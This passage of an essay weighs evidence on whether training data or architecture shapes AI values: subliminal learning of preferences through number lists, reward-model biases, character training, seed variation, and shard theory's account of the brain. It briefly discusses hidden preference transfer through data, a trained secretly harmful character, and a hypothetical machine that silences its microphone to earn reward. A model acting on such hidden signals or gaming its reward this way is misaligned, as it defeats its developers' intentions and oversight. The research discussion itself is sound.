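Later experiments have weakened the rule that teacher and student must start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models whose developers had separately varied the starting weights, the training text or its order. They found that some Pythia models released as having different starting weights had the same ones, so they trained new models.

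The table shows results for preferences passed through number lists. The first column of figures gives the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student. The second gives the median rise in probability among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
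| Pythia, same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
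| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some of the preference passed even between model families, so the models don't need to share starting weights. But it passed far more strongly within one model than between any two different models. Sharing starting weights helped much more than sharing the order of the training text among the Pythia models, but among the OLMo models, sharing the text seemed to help at least as much as sharing the weights. The effect therefore depends on how similar the two models are after their earlier training, and the random starting weights are only one source of that similarity.

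Tang and colleagues suggest that unrelated models might share a signal through number frequencies, since a teacher with a preference for elephants may write some numbers more often than usual. When they made new lists that kept only the frequencies of the numbers, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the usual preference from a teacher of the same model, while OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%. In a separate experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and sharing the teacher's model gave no consistent advantage. That result is less surprising because the probabilities included those for animal names, and removing them greatly reduced the effect.

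### Is a preference from number lists a value?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubted that subliminal learning is very general. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. They found the effect with LoRA in Qwen and Gemma models, but not in Llama 3.1, and not when they trained all of a model's weights.

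Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, replied that the earlier experiments had not used a suitable step size for each rank. After training on about 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible additions named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its weights. Training all the weights could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more lists. They think that limiting how much a model can change pushes it towards simpler solutions, and that acquiring the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit the lists.

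They also found that the preference could pass to a student whose base model differed from the teacher's, though only weakly.

The preference can disappear when the model is given a different name. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves. Each example began with an instruction identifying the model as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the model named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers. When the instruction identified it as Qwen, the figure was 0.9%, below the 8.9% measured before fine-tuning. Such a preference is hardly lasting, though shard theorists might be less troubled by this, since they expect values to depend on the circumstances that formed them.

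With that reservation, subliminal learning is good evidence against James Betker's original statement that only the dataset determines a model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence against the claim Chan reported, because shard theory already allows the initialisation to matter. A student with the teacher's architecture but different starting weights also fails to learn most of the preference, so architecture need not be the cause.

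The finding complicates comparisons between architectures, however, because two architectures can't share their starting weights. If a language model wrote part of the training data, a student model related to it could pick up some of its preferences while an unrelated student did not. Text written by people is therefore a better choice for researchers who want the same data to teach every model the same thing.

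### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

Developers more often try to instil values with a reward model than with number lists. A reward model scores possible answers so that an assistant can learn to give the ones people prefer. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a model based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest and one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

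The difference held for whole groups of words. Models based on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher than models based on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing ever.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then persisted. With about 100,000 pairs from another collection, it mostly disappeared. But a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

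These differences are close to values, and they persisted after every model received the same training. They are also relevant to Chan's condition that the networks be sufficiently large, because the researchers compared language models from the two families at sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Relative to Gemma, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with size.

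Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the base models, before any assistant training, but the evidence doesn't show what caused it there. Meta and Google trained the base models on different text, which could explain the whole difference. The result is therefore compatible with the view that data determines values, as long as "data" includes all the text a model was trained on, including the pretraining text.

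*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between models. It measured biases in judgement, such as choosing differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. Models with the same base were more alike than models that shared only their fine-tuning data, and the random seed added some variation. These biases are not values, but the base model also mattered more than the fine-tuning data in the reward models.

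### Teaching opinions and characters

Fine-tuning on a modest amount of data can have a much larger effect on the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on two collections of example answers. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

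The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant answers are neutral. The Alpaca dataset consists of machine-written tasks, and 67% of its relevant answers are supportive. Training on each dataset shifted the models' answers toward its most common stance. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Qwen models showed the same general pattern.

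Neither collection was meant to teach opinions, but each gave both model families a recognisable profile. This supports the view that data matters most. Bhatia and colleagues did not calculate how similar Llama and Qwen models became after the same training, so the families may still have differed in ways that aren't visible in the broad pattern.

The effects of the later stage of training depended more on what had come before. The researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides on each subject, and trained the models to prefer one side. One method, PPO, hardly changed the smaller Llama's stance on immigration in either direction. Another, DPO, raised its support by 53 points when it already leaned that way, but moved it only part of the way towards opposition. The effect of the same preferences therefore depended on the training method and the model's earlier leaning. This is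 a fairly ordinary kind of path dependence, in which a model more readily learns a view similar to one it already holds.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, come closest to measuring whether different models end up alike. They trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, with 4 to 8 billion weights, to have each of 11 characters. Some were a matter of style, such as a poetic assistant, and others concerned values, such as one that loves all living beings and one that secretly tries to cause harm. The training had three parts:

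1. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A larger model answered questions in that character, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own.
3. The smaller model wrote about itself and held conversations with itself in character, and then trained on the results.

The researchers tested the outcome by offering a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and telling it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A second model read the first model's answer to an ordinary request and judged which trait the first had chosen. After 25,000 such answers, the researchers could rank about 150 traits by how often the model chose them.

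The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before the training to 0.87 afterwards. The models started with noticeably different preferences and came to agree on most of them, including those about traits that the written statements did not mention.

This is probably the best evidence that the same material can give different language models similar characters, though the material was not quite the same because each model wrote part of its own training data. The statements also settled most of the choices. Training a model to be loving fairly directly teaches it to prefer "gentle" to "arrogant", so agreement on such pairs is a weak test of inductive bias. A better test would compare the models only on choices that the statements don't settle, such as whether to hide an unwelcome truth in order to be gentle.

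### A new seed and a slightly different personality

Some of the differences that remain between models may be due to chance. roon, an OpenAI employee who posts on X under that name, wrote that rerunning reinforcement learning on the same dataset with a new seed can produce a slightly different personality, because "you're taking a random walk through model space". He added that OpenAI tries to limit such changes because people grow fond of particular models, but finds it very hard.

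A reader brought the remark into the debate about AI values by quoting it in an online discussion to dispute the idea that repeating the training produces much the same mind. The remark describes experience inside a company and includes no figures. No published study appears to have repeated the reinforcement learning of a large assistant with several random seeds and measured how much its personality changed.

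The seed probably matters more in reinforcement learning than in training on fixed text, because the model learns from answers it has produced itself, and chance affects which answers it produces. If it happens to try a joke early on and earns a reward, it will joke more often and have more jokes to learn from. The greedy learner with two doors came to depend on its first choice in the same way.

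Smaller experiments offer some support. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models to favour the views of one American political party to varying degrees, using five sequences of training methods and three random seeds for each. The results of DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, varied least between seeds in all three models. The paper suggests that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, adds randomness because the model samples its own answers during training.

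The results of ordinary fine-tuning can also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on the same data with different seeds, and scored how readily they complied with harmful requests. The largest difference was in a Llama model with a billion weights, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Every copy was more harmful than the original model, so the seed affected only how much the harmfulness increased.

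Nief and colleagues found that, in subliminal learning, the random seed used to generate the teacher's number lists mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. Two sets of lists from the same teacher may differ in how well they transmit its preference, even if they look equally random to a person.

These effects are modest, in keeping with roon's "slightly", and none resembles a model turning from helpful to malicious because of its seed. But they limit what comparisons between families can show. The characters of Llama, Qwen and Gemma correlate at 0.87. If two runs of the same model correlated at 0.99, the families would still differ in character after the same training, but if the runs correlated at only 0.88, variation between runs would explain almost all of the difference between families.

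## The human brain: inborn rewards and learned values

Shard theory began as an account of people. Pope and Turner applied it to machines because they think brains and artificial networks learn in much the same way, so the brain is a fair test of the architecture claim. It is also a difficult one, because the circuits that learn and the circuits that supply reward develop together. An engineer can change an artificial network's architecture and its reward separately, but nobody can do this with a growing child's brain.

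### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's account rests on three assumptions:

1. Most of the brain learns from scratch. The genome lays out the cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, language and planning, but the connections within any small patch of it start out mostly random.
2. The brain learns by prediction. It constantly predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong.
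3. The brain learns by reward. Inborn circuits in the brainstem and midbrain respond to fairly simple things, such as the taste of sugar, and strengthen the thoughts that came just before.

Pope and Turner support the first assumption with an argument about where the brain stores ideas. Most people fear death, but each brain forms the idea of death from its own experience, and the cells that store it probably differ from one person to the next. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that runs from those cells to fear. Pope and Turner infer that many human values and biases must be learned rather than inborn.

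In his 2023 interview on AXRP, Pope qualified the first assumption. He said that the genome does specify how the regions of the cortex are arranged at birth, but that this arrangement contains little information about behaviour. Circuits that keep the heart beating are inborn, and he guessed that those that pull a hand away from pain are too, but an understanding of language is not. Animals can also learn to value things for which they have no inborn reward. If a trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound itself becomes rewarding.

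Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why anyone should believe this picture. Pope pointed out that AI engineers had arrived at a similar method, using a great deal of training on prediction and a little on reward. Filan replied that this is evidence only for someone who already thinks the brain resembles a deep network. Pope then cited studies in which a weighted sum of a language model's activations predicted activity in the brain's language areas much better than a weighted sum of an untrained model's activations did. These studies have the same weakness as the comparisons between image models and the visual cortex, since the weighted sum can leave out most of what the model represents.

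### What Pope grants to wiring

Filan also asked whether prediction and reward explain everything that people learn. Pope said they explain most of it but named other factors. He thought the distances between brain regions "probably" affect a person's values, because they make some computations easier than others. The amount of random noise in the brain's cells might also affect values, because noise during training affects which rules artificial networks learn. Infants also seem to look at faces more than at other things, which influences what they learn about.

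These concessions are consistent with the word "relatively" in Chan's sixth thesis, but they rule out the stronger view that wiring has no effect. Pope did not estimate how large the effects are, though he gave reasons to think other things matter more.

One of Pope's reasons came from an experiment on a small network that learned whether points on a plane lay inside a circle. After training, most small changes to its weights made the whole circle larger or smaller, instead of adding a bump around a single point. The network had acquired a bias towards circles from its data. Pope concluded that data determines inductive bias to a very great extent, and he expects the same of brains. The experiment shows that data can create a bias, but it didn't compare architectures, so it can't show that architecture contributes little.

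His other reason came from people with unusual brains or senses. Blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, although they receive very different sensory data. He said that people who have had only one hemisphere since soon after birth behave almost like everyone else. Evolution can hardly have prepared the brain for either situation, so he took these cases as a sign that human values form reliably under many conditions.

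People with one hemisphere are a more relevant case than blind people, because blindness mainly changes the data the brain learns from. Losing a hemisphere removes half of the cortex and leaves the deeper reward circuits largely in place, which is close to changing the architecture but keeping the same rewards. But the two hemispheres have similar designs, so the remaining one still learns in roughly the usual way. The change is much smaller than replacing a convolutional network with a transformer. Pope also cited no measurements of these people's values.

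### A part that learns and a part that steers

The first evidence Pope offered for his view was a series of posts by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter he revised in January 2026, he estimates that the learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and its output is useless at first. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution shaped its circuits directly.

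Byrnes compares the steering part to the section of a tax program that lists which form to attach in which state. The steering part contains many specific instructions, such as to produce goosebumps when the body is cold, or to start rewarding the cortex for finding food when the body is undernourished. Some of these work without learning. For example, a mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects dark shapes growing larger in the upper part of the mouse's view, which are often attacking birds, and makes the mouse run.

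That circuit can't use the visual cortex, for the same reason that genes can't connect fear directly to the idea of death. The visual cortex may learn to recognise growing dark shapes, but the cells that do this have no fixed location. The steering part therefore needs its own, cruder visual system. According to Byrnes, this is why the brain processes sights, tastes and smells twice.

This division may explain why animals want different things even when the learning parts of their brains are similar. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex learn in broadly similar ways, but in Byrnes's simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high social status. He calls this difference in rewards the main part of the explanation, so differences in the cortex may also matter.

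Chan's summary made Byrnes and the shard theorists sound further apart than they are. Chan wrote that Byrnes's steering part contains ready-made social instincts and complicated drives such as disgust, whereas in shard theory only rewards, learning methods and a few reactions are inborn. Byrnes replied that he more or less agreed with the description of shard theory too, and that "disgust" covers several things. The facial movements and accompanying feeling are inborn, but the concept of disgust is learned and differs between cultures. People also learn which situations disgust them, though an inborn circuit with direct access to taste and smell can trigger the reaction too. Chan then added a note that his wording had been imprecise.

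At the time, Byrnes was unsure how much of people's deference to authority is inborn, since a child could learn from ordinary experience not to annoy someone who hits. His revised chapter is more definite about social feelings in general. It attributes altruism, love, guilt and the sense of fairness to inborn social drives, though he warns that there may be no single circuit for what we call "altruism". *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which summarises his updated series, traces all human motivation ultimately to the steering part. An inborn reward can shape a preference that appears only later, so these claims don't depend on the disputed finding that infants prefer helpers.

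Some recent evidence about brain cells fits this division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases that classify mouse brain cells by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but mostly repeat the same few types. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko propose that a learning region can grow by repeating one design, while every inborn drive or reflex needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing.

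The paper also cites experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, and cases in which stimulating these deep regions made people feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. Its list of inborn drives includes compassion and curiosity. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. It uses Byrnes's terms and his comparison with business software, so it interprets new data through his theory rather than arriving at the theory independently. We would expect a great variety of cells if many drives are inborn, but that variety doesn't show that compassion is one of them.

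### The rats that wanted salt

On AXRP, Pope described an experiment that is hard to explain if values come only from past rewards. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and ran from the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that imitates the effects of severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although everything that had come out of it before had been unpleasant.

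Two simple learners in the rats' position could store different information about each object. The first stores a single number for how rewarding the object has been, which is −5 for the sprayer after several bad experiences. The second stores how much salt the object gives, which is 5 for the sprayer. An inborn circuit multiplies that amount by −1 when the body has enough salt and by +1 when it has too little.

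| | First learner's value for the sprayer | Second learner's value for the sprayer |
|---|---|---|
| Enough salt | −5 | −5 |
| Too little salt | −5 | +5 |

Both learners have had the same experiences and rewards, and both avoid the sprayer until the injection. Afterwards, only the second approaches it, as the rats did. The first would have to taste the salt water again while salt-deprived before it would approach.

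Pope described a mechanism like the second learner's and credited Byrnes with a similar explanation. In Pope's account, the genome sets up a part of the brain that learns to predict the taste of salt, whatever its source. When the body is short of salt, another inborn circuit attracts the animal to anything that predicts salt. A rat that relied on trial and error would probably die before it found a cure for salt deprivation.

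Filan objected that this sounded different from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a reward strengthens whatever led to it. Pope thought the difference was small and compared the rats to a language model trained on text with labels for good and bad behaviour. Changing the label in the prompt changes what the model writes without further training, much as salt deprivation changes what the rats seek.

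The comparison explains how the behaviour could work, but the simple version of shard theory still cannot account for it, because the rats' new attraction to the sprayer did not come from rewards they had received there. The condition of equal rewards is also less clear than it looked, since two animals with identical reward histories can want different things if one of them lacks the salt circuit. To hold rewards constant, a defender of the architecture claim has to hold constant all the inborn circuits that can make something attractive, including those that have not yet been active.

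### What twin studies can show

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. His evidence was that people's values are heritable. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that scores for political conservatism have a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4. Another 0.2 of the variation in scores would come from growing up in the same home, and the remaining 0.4 from other experiences, chance and measurement error. The calculation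 assumes, among other things, that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins'.

Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the shared home usually had little effect. He put the heritability of political values at about 0.4 and gave a similar figure for the main personality traits. He also cited studies that found some heritability in moral intuitions, religiosity and tastes in food. He was less confident about individual studies that nobody had repeated.

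These figures are consistent with Pope's expectations. On AXRP he denied that people are blank slates, and said his first guess for any trait would be that it is half genetic and half environmental. He disagrees with Miller about how genes have their effect, and thinks they act mainly through the reward circuits. For example, a child whose brain rewards sugar strongly is more likely to grow up loving sweets, although the child's genes contain no description of ice cream.

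Filan asked how this could work for religiosity, which is less directly tied to a basic reward than a liking for sugar is. Pope suggested that genes might affect how rewarding people find feelings such as awe. Someone who finds awe very rewarding would be more likely to enjoy religious services and keep attending them. This is possible, but Pope called it one of the harder cases and had no direct evidence for the mechanism.

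Heritability can't settle whether a value is inborn or learned, because it describes differences between people, not how a trait develops. If everyone were born with exactly the same love of sugar, its heritability would be zero, although it would be entirely inborn. A learned value can also be highly heritable. If tall teenagers get more praise for playing basketball and come to love the game, genes for height will be associated with a love of basketball. A heritability of 0.4 for political views therefore doesn't mean that 40% of a person's views come from their genes.

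Miller also attacked the argument about where ideas are stored. He wrote that genes never have to find a finished organ and copy it, and that evolution could not have produced a spine or a heart if they did. This objection seems to overlook that a learned idea, unlike a spine, has no fixed position. A spine develops in the same place in everyone, so genes can control what grows next to it.

His evidence about age is harder to dismiss. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood. He argued that shard theory implies heritability should fall with age, because genes set up the rewards before birth and experience has more influence afterward. Turner answered that reward circuits can become active at different times of life. Heritability may also rise because adults choose more of their own surroundings than children do, so people with different genes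 have increasingly different experiences.

Turner had already answered a similar objection from a reader of his and Pope's original essay. He wrote that skill at mathematics also seems to be heritable, but evolution probably didn't build it into the brain. Genes might affect how cells first connect in the regions later used for mathematics, or how well those regions learn. He expected similar explanations for heritable biases. When Miller pointed to genetic influences on wiring throughout the cortex, Turner answered that genes can affect wiring without specifying how to recognise a dog or how bold to be when flirting.

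That is a good defence of learning from scratch, but it weakens the architecture claim. If small inherited differences in how the cortex connects or learns give people different biases, then architecture affects values in the human brain, the case shard theory is based on. If genes act almost entirely through rewards, as Pope thinks, then architecture need not affect values. Twin studies can't distinguish between the two, because identical twins share the genes for both the cortex and the reward system.

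### A person with a dog's brain

One thought experiment tries to separate inborn rewards from learned values. In the 2024 discussion of her essay *Shard Theory*, on whether the theory is true of humans, Rishika Bose asked whether a person with an implanted dog's brain would grow up with different values. She pointed out that a dog's brain lacks the circuits for language, so the person would probably never learn to speak, let alone come to value arguing well.

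The defender of shard theory agreed that a dog's brain would change both the rewards and the abilities, but then considered each change separately. The defender thought a child with a dog's rewards might still slowly learn to value the diet that suited its human body. If only the reward circuits were human and the rest of the brain were a dog's, the defender expected the person's values to resemble those of a disabled person with similar mental abilities.

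Bose thought the disagreement was a matter of degree. She accepted that simple artificial agents might learn similar values from similar experiences, but suspected that architecture matters more in people and animals. The defender conceded that Chan's phrase about architecture could mislead when applied to natural brains.

If rewards and abilities are equal, does architecture have anything left to do? The answer depends on which inborn feature is under discussion.

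| Inborn feature | What it affects | Does it drop out when rewards and abilities are equal? |
|---|---|---|
| A taste for sugar | What the brain rewards | Yes |
| The size of the cortex | What the person can learn | Yes |
| Looking at faces in infancy | What the person learns about | Only if experiences are equal too |
| The circuit for salt | What the person wants when deprived | Only if "rewards" includes unused circuits |
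| The layout and noise of the cortex | Which rule the person learns | No |

The last row is inductive bias, which the cue-conflict tests measured in artificial networks. Two boys with the same rewards and abilities could walk to school past the same bakery, and differences in the layout of their cortexes could still lead one to care about his friend and the other about the buns. The defender wrote only that ability "largely" makes the details of the brain irrelevant, which allows for such an effect.

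Bose argues that shard theory leaves out top-down influences that may make learned values less tied to the situations that produced them. For example, one person bitten by a dog may become wary of that dog, while another concludes that all animals are dangerous. How widely a person generalizes from an experience could depend on how the brain's wiring connects general beliefs with particular memories.

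Nobody appears to have measured how large these remaining effects are in people, and the best available comparison is informal. People with one hemisphere have an altered learning part but, according to Pope, behave fairly ordinarily. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes the reverse case of high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who understood the world, themselves and language but seemed to lack some of the usual social drives. These cases suggest that reward circuits influence values more than the details of the cortex do, but they are weak evidence because Byrnes inferred the missing drives from behaviour, without examining anyone's hypothalamus.

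### What a machine would have to copy

In the brain, "architecture" can therefore mean two things that are usually separate in artificial networks. It can mean only the wiring that learns, as in Chan's comparison of a transformer with a convolutional network, or it can also include the circuits that supply reward. The human evidence for inborn influences on values is mostly about the reward circuits. Replacing those circuits in a machine would count as changing its rewards, which could affect its values even if the architecture claim is true.

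Pope wants AI to form values the way people do, and on the AXRP podcast he compared this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a painted copy also reproduces things nobody thought to specify, such as the texture of the brushstrokes. Nobody can list everything that matters about human values, so he thinks it is safer to repeat the process that produced them. He thinks today's networks already share the main elements of that process, prediction and reward. If so, the exact wiring of the learning part would be a minor concern.

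The comparison also supports the more cautious conclusion that if nobody knows which features of the human brain matter, the layout of the cortex may be one of them. A commenter on Miller's argument asked how far developers could depart from the settings that evolution gave the brain and still get a machine that broadly shared human values, a question that neither Pope nor Turner has answered experimentally.

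Byrnes emphasizes the steering part. He expects a general AI built like a brain to need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an inborn tendency to attend to people and language. It would not need social drives to be intelligent, as sociopaths show, so developers could build a capable machine without those drives. To include them, researchers would first have to work out how they function and then persuade developers to use them. Otherwise, the machine could have any reward its makers chose, such as a bank balance, and Byrnes considers radically inhuman motives the default result.

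In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes also distinguishes controlled AI from AI with social instincts. A developer who wanted a controlled machine might reward it for doing what its supervisor wants, but Byrnes says no one knows how to build such a drive. Copying human drives would also be difficult because there may be so many of them. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals, each of which may teach a different part of the cortex.

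Byrnes's position is better supported as an account of why people and squirrels want different things. But copying the steering part alone might not be enough, because its circuits respond to crude signals and depend on the learning part to connect those signals with the right ideas. If an inborn circuit gave a reward whenever the sound of crying stopped, a child might learn to comfort people. A machine with the same circuit might also learn to comfort them, or it might learn to switch off its microphone. Both behaviors would earn the reward, and which one the machine learned could depend on its experience, starting weights or architecture.
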